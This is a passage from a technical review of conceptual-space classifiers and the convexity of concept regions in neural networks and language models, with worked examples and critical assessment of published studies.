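The class and the betweenness do not change, but the reason changes from "sweetness and sourness equally" to "mainly sweetness". The counterfactual (4, 7) stays the same only because this fruit lies on the line between the two prototypes. For a fruit at (5, 7), the nearest boundary point moves from (4.5, 7.5) to (4.2, 7.8).

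The terms of the contrast show whether a class depends on the weights. For the fruit at (5, 6), both dimensions favour "orange" over "lemon" and over "banana", so no positive weights can change its class. For the fruit at (5, 9), sourness contributes 16 towards "lemon" and sweetness 8 against, so it is a lemon only if sweetness has less than twice the weight of sourness. A program could add this to its explanation: "This is a lemon unless sweetness counts at least twice as much as sourness."

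Changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights. If a designer records sourness on a scale from 0 to 100 but leaves the weights alone, squared sourness differences become a hundred times larger. The fruit at (5, 6) is still classified as an orange, but the share of sweetness in the contrast with the lemon falls from 50 to 1 percent. Dividing the weight of sourness by 100 restores the original explanation.

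A curved change of scale is harder to undo. If the designer measures sourness by acid concentration and then switches to its logarithm, equal steps on the old scale become unequal on the new one. The fruit will usually no longer be halfway between the two known oranges, and "one unit sourer" will describe a different change. The order of the values stays the same. The fruit is less sweet and sourer than a typical orange on any scale that keeps this order, so a program can safely report that comparison even when the choice of scale is uncertain.

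## Classifiers built on conceptual spaces

Few researchers have built a complete system that places measurements in a conceptual space and gives the user a class and the reason for it. *Learning Conceptual Space Representations of Interrelated Concepts* attributes the slow adoption of conceptual spaces in AI to a lack of automated methods for learning them from data. Banaee, Schaffernicht and Loutfi (2018) proposed such a method in *Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*. Their program builds a space from a table of labelled measurements and describes new items in English.

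### From a table of measurements to domains

The table has a row for each item, with a column for each named feature and a class label. Banaee and colleagues tried the program on 72 leaves from six plant species, using eight features such as elongation and lobedness (how lobed the outline is). They also tried it on 78 short stretches of heart-rate and breathing records, each an increase, a decrease, a spike or an oscillation, using nine features such as slope and duration.

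For each class, the program looks for the features that best distinguish it from all the others. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps in predicting another. It chooses the features one at a time, always taking the feature $X$ with the highest value of

$$I(Y;X)-\beta\sum_{X'\in S}I(X;X').$$

Here $Y$ records whether an item belongs to the class, $S$ is the set of features already chosen, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for redundancy. In an invented example, the program has already chosen elongation for oleander leaves, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Aspect ratio has a mutual information of 0.55 with the class and 0.8 with elongation, so it scores 0.15. Lobedness has less mutual information with the class (0.3) but also much less with elongation (0.1), so it scores 0.25 and is chosen next. The scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, become the salience weights for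 that class.

The program then groups the chosen features into domains. A candidate domain is a set of features that all rank highly for the same classes. To score it, the program multiplies the weights of the features for each class, adds up these products and divides by the number of features. Since no weight exceeds 1, the score favours domains with few features and many classes. The program turns the best candidate into a domain, removes its features from the list and repeats the search. For the leaves, this produced three domains:

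| Domain | Dimensions | Species with a region in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | elongation, aspect ratio, eccentricity | English holly, silver lime, oleander |
| 2 | solidity, isoperimetric factor | oak, Japanese maple |
| 3 | lobedness | grey willow, Japanese maple |

(Solidity measures how well a leaf fits a convex shape, and the isoperimetric factor is low for winding outlines.)

These are not quite domains in Gärdenfors's sense. Two features are grouped together because they help to identify the same species, which is not evidence that people perceive them as integral. Banaee and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They suggest that the first domain represents the convexity of the leaves, but all three of its features measure roughly how far a leaf is from being round. The features therefore overlap considerably despite the penalty for redundancy, and an explanation that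 cited them separately would give much the same reason three times. The domains for the heart and breathing records are easier to interpret. One contains slope and the difference between start and end values, so it represents the direction of a trend, while the other represents its shape.

### From a region to a sentence

In each domain, the region for a class is the convex hull of its training examples. No domain has more than three dimensions, which helps because the data set averages only twelve leaves per species. Banaee and colleagues preferred hulls to a Voronoi tessellation because a tessellation also assigns a class the space far beyond its examples. With hulls, the program can identify a leaf as unlike any species in its training data.

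A new item inside a region has a membership of 1. Outside the region, membership falls exponentially with distance, as in Bechberger and Kühnberger's model, but it becomes 0 beyond a cut-off that can differ between regions. If the item belongs to a region in a domain to any degree, the program uses the name of that region's class. If it belongs to none, the program describes the item's position with words such as "round" or "lobed", which the designers assigned to ranges of each dimension. A template joins the two parts with "but" or "also".

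One result is "This leaf is like Grey Willow, but it is round with slightly serrated margin." Grey willow has a region only in the third domain, so "like Grey Willow" means only that the leaf is about as lobed as a willow leaf. Japanese maple has regions in two domains, but the program uses the higher of the two memberships, so a leaf needs to match in only one. A reader who pictures a whole willow or maple leaf will infer more than the program has computed.

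Banaee and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the same leaf. It has smooth edges and a membership of 0.85 in silver lime in their step-by-step example, but is slightly serrated and like a grey willow in their list of results. At least one description must be a mistake or come from a different version of the space.

### What the survey measured

Banaee and colleagues tested the sentences in an online survey. Participants read a description and chose the matching picture from four. They were right 73 percent of the time for leaves and 79 percent for heart and breathing records, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The survey received 102 valid responses for the leaves and 98 for the records. People could respond more than once, and the researchers estimate that about 100 took part, most with a background in computing. One in five of those who saw the leaves had known none of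 the botanical terms before the survey introduced them.

This tests understanding, because participants could get the answers wrong. The results show that the sentences contain enough information to identify a picture, though the wrong pictures were chosen at random and some were probably easy to rule out. The survey did not test whether participants understood why the program had compared a leaf with a willow.

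Participants who chose the wrong picture tended to make the same mistakes. For 73 percent of the leaves and 76 percent of the records, the most common wrong answer was the item nearest to the correct one in the conceptual space. In a single space with all the original features, the figures were 46 and 29 percent. Banaee and colleagues take this as evidence that their space captures how people perceive similarity. But participants were working from sentences the program had generated from that space. Two leaves with nearly the same coordinates get nearly the same sentence, so people would confuse them even if they looked quite different.

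In the second part, participants saw a picture with three descriptions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one helped them identify it. Two of the descriptions came from programs that used all the features in one space. One program built a convex region for each class, and the other divided the whole space into Voronoi cells.

| Method | Description of the same leaf | Leaves | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
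| Conceptual space | "like Grey Willow, but it is round with slightly serrated margin" | 3.62 | 3.76 |
| Convex regions, one space | "round, wide, connected and entire, with a smooth margin and no indentation" | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Voronoi cells, one space | "similar to English Holly, also has some similarity to Grey Willow" | 2.72 | 3.36 |

The differences between the conceptual space and the other methods were statistically significant, and Banaee and colleagues attribute them to the division into domains. A simpler explanation is that the conceptual-space descriptions combine a familiar example with a list of qualities, while the second method mostly gives only qualities and the third gives only examples. A fairer comparison method would have named the nearest species in the single space and then listed the main differences. The picture test did not include the other methods, so it provides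 no evidence that conceptual spaces produce more informative descriptions than those methods do.

The survey also can't measure how accurate the program is as a classifier. The test leaves came from species outside the training data, so none of the program's species names could be correct. Banaee and colleagues report no accuracy for new leaves of the six known species. They say they wanted to find meaningful features, not to classify the data.

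### Recognizing tools by their use

*Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent* (Galetić and Nottle, 2022) describes a classifier the two designed at Airbus for "cobots", robots that work alongside people in factories. Aircraft factories use many specialized tools that appear in few photographs, so an image-recognition network would have little training data. The classifier instead represents a tool by physical properties, such as size, shape and texture, and by what people use it for.

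Each concept has a membership function $\mu_i$ for each dimension, which gives the typicality of a value on a scale from 0 to 1. The program learns it from how often labelled examples have that value. Each concept also has weights $w_i$, which are supposed to be higher for properties that vary little among its members. Colour, for example, should count for more in oranges than in apples. The typicality of an object $q$ for a concept $C$ is

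$$R_C(q)=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\mu_i(q)^2}$$

and the program chooses the concept with the highest result.

In an invented example, a riveting tool looks much like a drill:

| Concept | Size | Shape | Colour | Use | Typicality, equal weights | Typicality, use counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Riveter | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

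With equal weights, the program classifies the tool as a drill. If use has more than about 1.3 times the weight of each other property, the program classifies it as a riveter. Galetić and Nottle argue that use should count most for tools, which seems right, since a worker who asks for a riveter doesn't care whether it looks like a drill. But they set the weights by hand in their demonstration and left a systematic way of measuring them to later work.

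Information about uses comes from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge with 8 million concepts and 21 million links between them. Volunteers provided some of its statements, such as that a drill is for making holes. Galetić and Nottle combine statements with similar meanings and convert ConceptNet's weights for them into numbers that add up to 1. Drilling holes gets a membership of 0.9999997 in "drill", which they call reasonable. But the conversion exaggerates differences. All other uses share the remaining 0.0000003, so a drill used to drive screws would have almost no membership in "drill" on this dimension.

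A program can look up the uses of a drill in ConceptNet only if it already has the word "drill". To recognize an unfamiliar tool by its use, a robot would have to see someone using it or get that information another way. Galetić and Nottle mention video recognition as a possible source but do not use it yet.

They tested the design in a simulated factory. The simulator gave the program the true values of properties such as colour, texture and use, so the test left out most of the difficulty of perception. In a real factory, the robot would need a detector for each property. For shape, they propose to build on Bechberger's work, in which even the best network's predictions were too inaccurate for practical use.

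The finished system could tell a worker that an object is a drill because it has the right size and shape and is used for drilling. It can also chart how typical the object is on each dimension. Galetić and Nottle do not report accuracy, the number of training examples or a comparison with another classifier. To validate the approach, they asked the people responsible for Airbus's technical plans for AI and robotics, who confirmed that it fits those plans. This shows some interest within the company, but nobody tested whether workers understood the explanations or made better decisions with them.

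*Flexible and Inherently Comprehensible Knowledge Representation for Data-Efficient Learning* (Galetić and Nottle, 2023) presents learning from little data as a main benefit of the approach. This is plausible, because a robot that already recognizes steel, cylinders and drilling should need only a few labelled examples to learn a tool with those properties. But the detectors for steel and cylinders also need training data, although it can come from other objects. The membership functions are another difficulty, because five labelled drills will not cover most possible sizes. A good test would compare the system with a pretrained vision model after one, five and twenty examples of each tool.

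Galetić and Nottle chose the robot's dimensions themselves. *ConceptTree* (2026), a system for explaining how a robot chooses its next action, uses a language model such as GPT-5.4 to propose them. The model receives a description of the task, a list of the robot's skills and an expert's sequence of actions. It returns yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an object is visible, a container is open or one object is inside another. This saves experts a lot of work, though the designers still decide which kinds of concept the model may propose. Yes-or-no concepts can't represent a drawer that is nearly closed, so the result is not a conceptual space.

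### Chess strategies as regions

A more recent system applies conceptual spaces to situations that change over time. Banaee and Lowry (2026), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, represent a chess position as a point on seven dimensions, including material, mobility, pressure and vulnerability. A program computes most of these by simple counting. Mobility, for example, is the number of legal moves, and material is the difference in the value of the pieces. A game becomes two paths through the space, one for each player, because the same position can be strong for White and weak for Black.

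Banaee and Lowry defined regions for three strategies: a king attack, a positional sacrifice and space domination. The program recognizes a strategy when a player's path stays in that strategy's region for consecutive moves and heads towards the centre. This condition is meant to exclude positions that enter a region briefly by chance. In a 1962 game between Tal and Hecht, White's path stayed in the king-attack region for three moves after move 15. In a 1961 game between Petrosian and Pachman, it stayed in the positional-sacrifice region for two moves after move 13. The program's results matched expert commentary on both games.

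Two games are too few to estimate how often the program is right. Both games contain the strategy the program reported, so they provide no evidence about false alarms in games without it. Banaee and Lowry acknowledge that the validation is only qualitative. They set the boundaries of the regions by hand, using chess principles and expert knowledge, and propose learning them from data as future work.

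Their definition of a king attack is also inconsistent. At first it requires low vulnerability, because the attacker should keep their own king safe, but the account of how the program recognizes the strategy requires high vulnerability. An advantage of named dimensions is that a chess player can notice this contradiction without reading any code. But if the program uses one definition and its explanations use the other, the explanations will mislead users about a central part of the strategy.

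### A layer between perception and symbols

Lieto and colleagues propose conceptual spaces as a common language between the parts of a cognitive architecture, a program that models the general organization of a mind, including its memory, perception and reasoning. A neural network would turn images into points, the conceptual space would compare them with typical examples, and symbolic rules would handle longer chains of reasoning.

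They base this division on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Recognizing Fido as a dog from his bark, fur and wagging tail is fast, while working out where a concept belongs in a taxonomy is slow and usually takes training. Lieto and colleagues mention systems that use conceptual spaces for the first task and symbolic representations for the second. Researchers have integrated these systems with the established architectures ACT-R and CLARION. If the conceptual space placed a whale among the fish, for example, a symbolic rule could correct this, and the explanation could include both the resemblance and the correction.

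Lieto and colleagues also argue that conceptual spaces combine typical examples better than logic. Their example is a zebra with polka dots, which is a poor example of a zebra but an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra. In fuzzy logic, something can't be "a zebra and polka-dotted" to a higher degree than it is a zebra. In a conceptual space, typicality can depend on the distance to the centre of a region, and the overlap of two regions has its own centre. Suppose "zebra" covers 0 to 10 on some dimension and "polka-dotted thing" covers 8 to 20. An animal at 9 is 4 from the centre of the first and 5 from the centre of the second, but at the centre of the overlap.

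This works only if the regions overlap. If the region for "zebra" contains only striped animals, there is no overlap, and the program needs a procedure like the one for "purple banana", which replaces one property with another. Lieto and colleagues make a theoretical case for the common layer, so it remains open how much it would help a user understand a particular decision.

### Testing whether people understand

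Some recent systems explain images with named concepts but do not place them in a conceptual space, and their user studies show other ways to test understanding. In *ConEx* (2026), participants rated sets of concepts for ten image classes on a ten-point scale, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. These ratings measure how good the concepts seem, so people might rate "beak" and "feathers" highly for a bird even if the classifier mostly relied on the sky behind it.

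Tasks with right and wrong answers provide better evidence. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions. In one task, they had to find the odd one out of five pictures, so guessing would succeed at most one time in five. In others, they chose another picture of the same concept or named the concept in one or two words. *CFM* (2026) describes a much larger study of a vision model's concepts, with 3,100 questions about whether the concepts were consistent, well named and correctly related to each other, each intended for five online workers.

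A concept that everyone can recognize and name may still have little influence on the output. Researchers could therefore test whether people understand the decisions of a classifier built on a conceptual space. One group would see only that a fruit was labeled an orange. Another would also see that it was labeled an orange rather than a lemon because it is sweeter and less sour. Both groups would then predict the label of a slightly sourer fruit. If the second group did no better, the explanation would have added little, even if people rated it highly.

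### Do readable dimensions cost accuracy?

A designer who restricts a classifier to dimensions that people can name may have to leave out useful information. Banaee and colleagues excluded the area and perimeter of the leaves, which they admit might help with classification but consider less meaningful in a description. This seems too strict, since "a large leaf" is easy to understand. They did not measure the effect of the exclusion.

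Their system, the 2022 Airbus demonstration and the chess program therefore can't show whether readability reduces accuracy. Derrac and Schockaert's classifiers did slightly worse than a support vector machine on film genres but slightly better on places. The rock study suggests that part of any loss of accuracy can come from an incomplete list of dimensions, which a designer can extend.

Cynthia Rudin, who also objects to explanations added afterwards, rejects the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Interpretable models can even end up more accurate, because their designers can find and correct mistakes in the data or the model.

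Her argument applies well to the leaves, because each measurement already has a name. To test it, one could train an ordinary classifier on every available measurement, including area and perimeter, and compare it with the conceptual space on new leaves of the same six species. The argument is harder to apply to the Airbus robot, which in a real factory would start from camera images. Even if its tools were easy to tell apart by size, shape and use, the robot could still confuse them if it estimated those properties wrongly. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on true properties with its accuracy on estimated ones would show how much of the error comes from perception.

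The chess program illustrates Rudin's point about corrections. Once a reader has noticed that "vulnerability" is low in one definition and high in the other, Banaee and Lowry can decide which they meant and change a single boundary. If a neural network had learned the same mistake, they would first have to discover it, probably from games the network misjudged.

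## Whether ordinary neural networks form convex concept regions

Training an ordinary neural network does not specify what shape its concepts should have. Each layer of the network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. These numbers are coordinates in the layer's latent space, whose axes usually have no interpretable meaning. A photograph is a point in each of these spaces, and the photographs that the network classifies as cats form a region in each. If such regions are convex, the network's concepts have at least the shape that Gärdenfors expects of human concepts, and a program could use betweenness to explain the network's decisions.

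### Why the last layer is always convex

Most classifiers end with a softmax layer. It takes the point $z$ from the layer before and computes a linear score for each class $k$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$a_k(z)=w_k\cdot z+b_k,\qquad p_k(z)=\frac{e^{a_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(z)}}$$

The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential function always increases, so the most probable class is the one with the highest score. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both belong to class $k$, and let $z=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y$ be a point between them. Because the scores are linear, the lead of $k$ over any other class $j$ at $z$ is

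$$a_k(z)-a_j(z)=\lambda\,[a_k(x)-a_j(x)]+(1-\lambda)\,[a_k(y)-a_j(y)].$$

Both brackets are positive, so $z$ also belongs to class $k$, and the region is convex. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) uses this proof to explain why one might expect convexity in neural networks.

The nearest-prototype rule is a special case of the linear rule used by a softmax layer. The prototype $p_k$ with the smallest squared distance to $z$ also has the highest linear score $p_k\cdot z-\tfrac12\|p_k\|^2$. For the fruit at (5, 6), the scores are 21.5 for lemon, 29.5 for orange and 13.5 for banana, so a softmax layer with these scores would give "orange" a probability of 99.97 percent. But the weights $w_k$ of a softmax layer need not correspond to typical members of the classes.

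The proof holds regardless of what the network has learned. A softmax layer trained on random labels would also have convex regions, so convexity there is not evidence that a network's concepts are like human ones. That evidence has to come from earlier layers or from a stricter measure.

### Why earlier layers may not be

Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other, so its active region is a half-space, which is convex. A network of these units divides the input space into convex pieces and computes a linear function on each. But one class can cover many pieces, and a union of convex pieces need not be convex.

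Two units are enough to recognize people whose height $x$ is "far from average" in the earlier sense:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,-x-2).$$

The network assigns a person to the class if $h_1+h_2>0$. The class is convex in the space of $h_1$ and $h_2$, where it lies on one side of a straight line, even though it isn't convex on $x$. A person at $x=3$ becomes the point (1, 0) and a person at $x=-3$ becomes (0, 1). The point halfway between them, (½, ½), also belongs to the class, but no height produces it, because nobody is very tall and very short at once. Convexity in a latent space can therefore depend on points that don't correspond to any possible input.

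With enough units, a deep network can approximate a region of any shape, including one in several disconnected parts. Tětková and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism transformer networks use to combine information from different parts of an input, also favours convexity because it contains softmax functions. But the softmax in attention sets the weights for an average and does not choose a class, so the proof does not directly show anything about the class regions.

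Radial-basis units resemble prototypes more closely. Each has a centre $p$ and responds to an input $x$ with strength $e^{-\|x-p\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the response is strongest at the centre and falls off with distance. As Balkenius and Gärdenfors point out, anyone who accepts prototype theory should also expect convex regions. A network with one radial-basis unit per class forms such regions if all the units have the same width $\sigma$, since the most active unit is then the one with the nearest centre.

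Radial-basis units with different widths don't guarantee convex concept regions. If the unit for dogs is twice as wide as the one for foxes, the dog region has a gap in the middle, as in Hernández-Conde's example of the unfamiliar fox. However, few of today's large networks use radial-basis units.

### Two ways to measure convexity

Theory does not settle whether concept regions are convex in the earlier layers, so Tětková and colleagues developed two scores to measure this. For Euclidean convexity, they take two items that the network puts in the same class and mark ten equally spaced points on the straight line between them in a given layer. They feed each point into the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still puts in that class.

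To measure graph convexity, the researchers connect each item to its ten nearest neighbours in the layer and find the shortest path between two items of the same class. The score is the share of intermediate items on the path that belong to that class. For example, a path from one cat to another through a cat, a dog and a cat scores two thirds. The score is 1 if the two items are directly connected and 0 if there is no path between them. Both methods average the scores over many pairs.

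The two scores can disagree. If a class forms a crescent, a path can follow the curve, but the straight line from tip to tip leaves the class. If a class forms two distant clusters, the line between them may stay inside the region even though the shortest path goes through items of another class or no path exists. Across the classes that Tětková and colleagues studied, the correlation between the scores was 0.57. Graph convexity has the advantage that its paths contain only real items, so it never depends on impossible points such as (½, ½).

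Transforming the space can also affect the two scores differently. Rotating, stretching or skewing it leaves every Euclidean-convex region convex. Rotation and uniform scaling also preserve graph convexity, but stretching a single axis can give items new neighbours. Changing the salience weights of a conceptual space rescales individual axes, so it can change graph convexity but not Euclidean convexity.

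### Results for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues tested five pretrained networks, one for each kind of data. They first left each network unchanged and trained only a new final layer to predict the classes. Then they fine-tuned the network by continuing to train its earlier layers on the same classes. The baseline in the table is the graph convexity with randomly assigned labels.

| Data | Classes | Random baseline | Accuracy with new final layer only | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
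|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist-sensor records of activity | 4 | 25.1% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.2% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5.1% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 12.7% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

With $C$ classes of similar size, the baseline is about $1/C$, the probability that an item on a path belongs to the right class by chance. All the measured scores were well above this baseline before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4 percent before fine-tuning and 98.9 percent after. For the activity records, Euclidean convexity was already about 80 percent in the first part of the network that the researchers measured.

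Tětková and colleagues conclude that approximate convexity is pervasive. Their scores fit that description, but any representation that puts similar items near each other will beat the random baseline, even if its regions are quite irregular. Imel and Zaslavsky set a harder test for colour words by comparing real categories with shifted copies that had much the same structure. For networks, one could compare a trained network with an untrained one or with the raw pixels.

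Some of the rise in Euclidean convexity from layer to layer is also inevitable, because the score must reach 100 percent in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues define each class by the network's own output instead of the correct label, so a convex region can contain misclassified examples. Before fine-tuning, the photograph network misclassified more than half of the photographs, yet its regions in the last layer were perfectly convex in the Euclidean sense.

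In the last layer, graph convexity is more informative because the softmax proof doesn't guarantee it. It stayed below 100 percent, in some cases well below. For the activity records, the researchers think this is because a class such as "sedentary" contains several disconnected groups of records. For the newsgroup posts, they think it is because posts on closely related topics lie so close together that the shortest path between two posts on one topic goes through posts on the other.

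### Does convexity predict learning?

Gärdenfors argues that convexity helps people learn from few examples. If something similar is true of networks, a fine-tuned network should be better at recognizing the classes that were more convex before fine-tuning. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university in Denmark, presents this as one of the main findings of the study's published version in *Nature Communications*. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, suggests in the article that convexity could indicate a model's potential for a particular task.

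A class's convexity before fine-tuning is weakly related to its recall afterwards, which is the share of its items that the network correctly identifies. Tětková and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounts for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in recall.

The supplement to the published version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), reports a slightly higher correlation of 0.265 between graph convexity and accuracy for the 1,000 classes of photographs. It also fits a straight line to each kind of data. The line accounts for 7 percent of the variation in recall for photographs, 12 percent for newsgroup posts, 18 percent for blood cells, 1 percent for spoken digits and 69 percent for activities. The figure for activities is weak evidence because the line was fitted to only four points,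 one for each class. For digits, there was hardly any variation to explain because the network recognized nearly all of them.

When all five kinds of data are combined (including only 50 of the 1,000 classes of photographs), the line accounts for 27 percent. This figure summarizes the individual results poorly because scores depend on the number of classes and, as the 2023 version warns, are not directly comparable between kinds of data. Having few classes may by itself give a task both higher convexity and higher recall.

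In the supplement's statistical test, a straight line fits significantly better than a constant only for the combined data. That is probably too cautious for photographs, since a correlation of 0.265 across 1,000 classes would almost never occur by chance. Graph convexity also predicted accuracy better than three estimates of intrinsic dimension (the number of parameters needed to describe a class's representations), whose correlations with accuracy were all below 0.1. So convexity before fine-tuning does predict which photographs the network will recognize, but only weakly.

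These results compare classes within a network, so they don't show that a developer should choose the pretrained network with the most convex classes. They also don't show that convexity causes better learning. Zebras, for example, look like each other and unlike everything else, which could make the class both more convex and easier to learn.

### Convex regions and human similarity

Jensen quotes Lenka Tětková as saying that properties such as convexity bring us closer to machines that "think" in ways more comprehensible to people. But convexity concerns the shape of each region, and similarity judgements also depend on where the regions are. A network could have a convex region for each class and still arrange the classes in a way that makes no sense to us, such as putting apples next to cars and lemons next to airplanes. Given an apple, a lemon and a car, most people would choose the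 car as the odd one out, but by the network's distances it would be the lemon.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether convexity and alignment with humans go together. They used the THINGS pictures and people's odd-one-out choices among them. For each set of three pictures, they found the two that were closest in a given layer of a network and treated the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33 percent of the time. People agree with one another about 67 percent of the time, so a network can't be expected to do better than that.

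They measured graph convexity for 27 broad categories in the same layers. They tested three vision transformers (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), each in a smaller "base" and a "large" version, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. The correlation between convexity and agreement with people was 0.91 in the first half of the layers. In the second half, it was 0.4 for pretrained networks and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

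The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Each data point is a layer, and both measures rise with depth in the first half. Any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. The effects of fine-tuning on the last layer are more revealing:

| Network | Convexity before | Convexity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
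|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.3% |

Convexity rose in all six networks, but agreement with people rose clearly in only two. In the base version of data2vec, agreement fell almost to chance while convexity rose by 26 points. A plausible explanation, which Dorszewski and colleagues also consider, is that a classifier only has to separate its classes, and placing cats closer to dogs than to trucks does not help it do that.

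They then tried the reverse by fitting a linear transformation of each network's latent space, plus a shift, to match people's choices. In the last layer, this raised agreement with those choices by about 14 points on average. Graph convexity rose by an average of 3.1 points in the pretrained networks, although it fell in one of the six, and it fell by an average of 2.5 points in the fine-tuned networks. So making a network's similarities more like people's does not reliably make its regions more convex, and the changes in convexity are small.

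The middle layers usually agreed with people better than the last layer did. The best middle layer, in the fine-tuned large version of BEiT, reached 47.4 percent without the transformation, compared with 36.3 percent in that model's last layer. One possible reason is that BEiT and data2vec learn during pretraining to fill in hidden parts of an image, so their later layers may return to the details needed for this.

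A network and a brain area can also classify concepts equally well while arranging them differently. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans to study how well linear classifiers could recognize concepts from activity in different visual areas. Accuracy varied between areas mainly because of the distance between the concepts' centres. In most network layers, the main factor was the number of dimensions over which each concept spread.

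### Polytopes and lattices in language models

A language model doesn't usually have one output class per concept, so researchers must first decide which points belong to a concept. Park and colleagues, for example, identify a concept by the words that fall under it, so "animal" covers words such as "predator", "bird" and "dog". They represent each concept as a polytope, a region with flat faces, and link hierarchies of concepts to right angles between vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes their work as extending the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent features as directions.

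Representing concepts as polytopes doesn't by itself test whether they are convex, because any set of points has a convex hull, even a set of unrelated words. A test would have to check whether a concept's polytope also contains words that don't belong to the concept. Even this test is weak in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the hull of a few hundred words will contain almost no other words.

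Xiong objects to defining a concept only by its members, since this leaves out the attributes they share. For Xiong, each attribute is a half-space, with a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. "Bird" might require feathers, flight and laying eggs, while "eagle" adds hunting. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. Ordered this way, the concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most specific concept that covers both (their join) and a most general one that falls under both (their meet). Clark and colleagues ordered their lists of features in much the same way.

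To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, foods, events and mental phenomena from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of others. GPT-4o proposed yes-or-no attributes for each domain and decided which words had them. For each attribute, Xiong computed a direction in the embedding space of a language model:

$$d=(\Sigma_++\Sigma_-+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of words with and without the attribute. The matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how much the vectors vary within each group, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along $d$.

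Accounting for the variation can correct a misleading difference between averages, such as the direction (6, 8) that banana and cucumber gave for sweetness. If larger groups had the same difference between their averages, but a combined variance of 1 in sweetness and 16 in yellowness, the formula would give (6, 0.5) when $\lambda$ is negligible. A strawberry at (8, 0) would then score 48 and a lemon at (2, 9) would score 16.5, so the strawberry would correctly rank as sweeter.

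The best of three models with seven or eight billion parameters reached an F1 of 83 percent on the attributes of animals and plants, 80 percent on foods, 75 percent on mental phenomena and 72 percent on events. Random directions scored between 45 and 50 percent. These scores test convexity better than drawing a polytope does, because words can fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Like Jäger's test of colour words, the method imposes flat boundaries and counts how often they classify correctly. But the labels come from another language model, so the scores partly measure agreement between language models.

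Xiong also tested whether one concept falls under another. Each concept gets a profile, with one number per attribute, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the numbers for concepts $A$ and $B$, the degree to which $A$ is a kind of $B$ is

$$\frac{\sum_m\ln(1+e^{b_m})\,\sigma(a_m)}{\sum_m\ln(1+e^{b_m})},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In an invented example with the attributes "has feathers" and "hunts", bird is (1, 0), eagle is (0.71, 0.71) and cat is (0, 1). The formula gives 0.67 for "an eagle is a bird", 0.62 for "a bird is an eagle" and 0.58 for "a cat is a bird". The order is right, but the values are close together because an attribute with a value of 0 still counts half. On WordNet, the method reached an F1 of up to 77 percent for animals and 70 percent for mental phenomena. These results support a rough ordering of concepts by generality, but not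 strict containment of one region in another.

The meets are less convincing than the joins. The join of "dog" and "wolf" includes "predator", "animal" and "canine", as it should. Their meet should contain only things that are both dogs and wolves, but the top results include "terrier" and "beagle". For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", the top results include "pony" and "stallion". Xiong treats these as meaningful refinements, but a pony isn't a zebra. The method seems to find more specific words related to the first concept instead of words for what the two concepts share.

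Defining concepts by required attributes also brings back a problem that prototypes were meant to avoid. Penguins don't fly, so a strict region for "bird" that requires flight excludes them. Xiong's graded version lets a strong match on feathers compensate for not flying, but the concept is then no longer exactly the intersection of half-spaces.

### Emotions in a conceptual belief space

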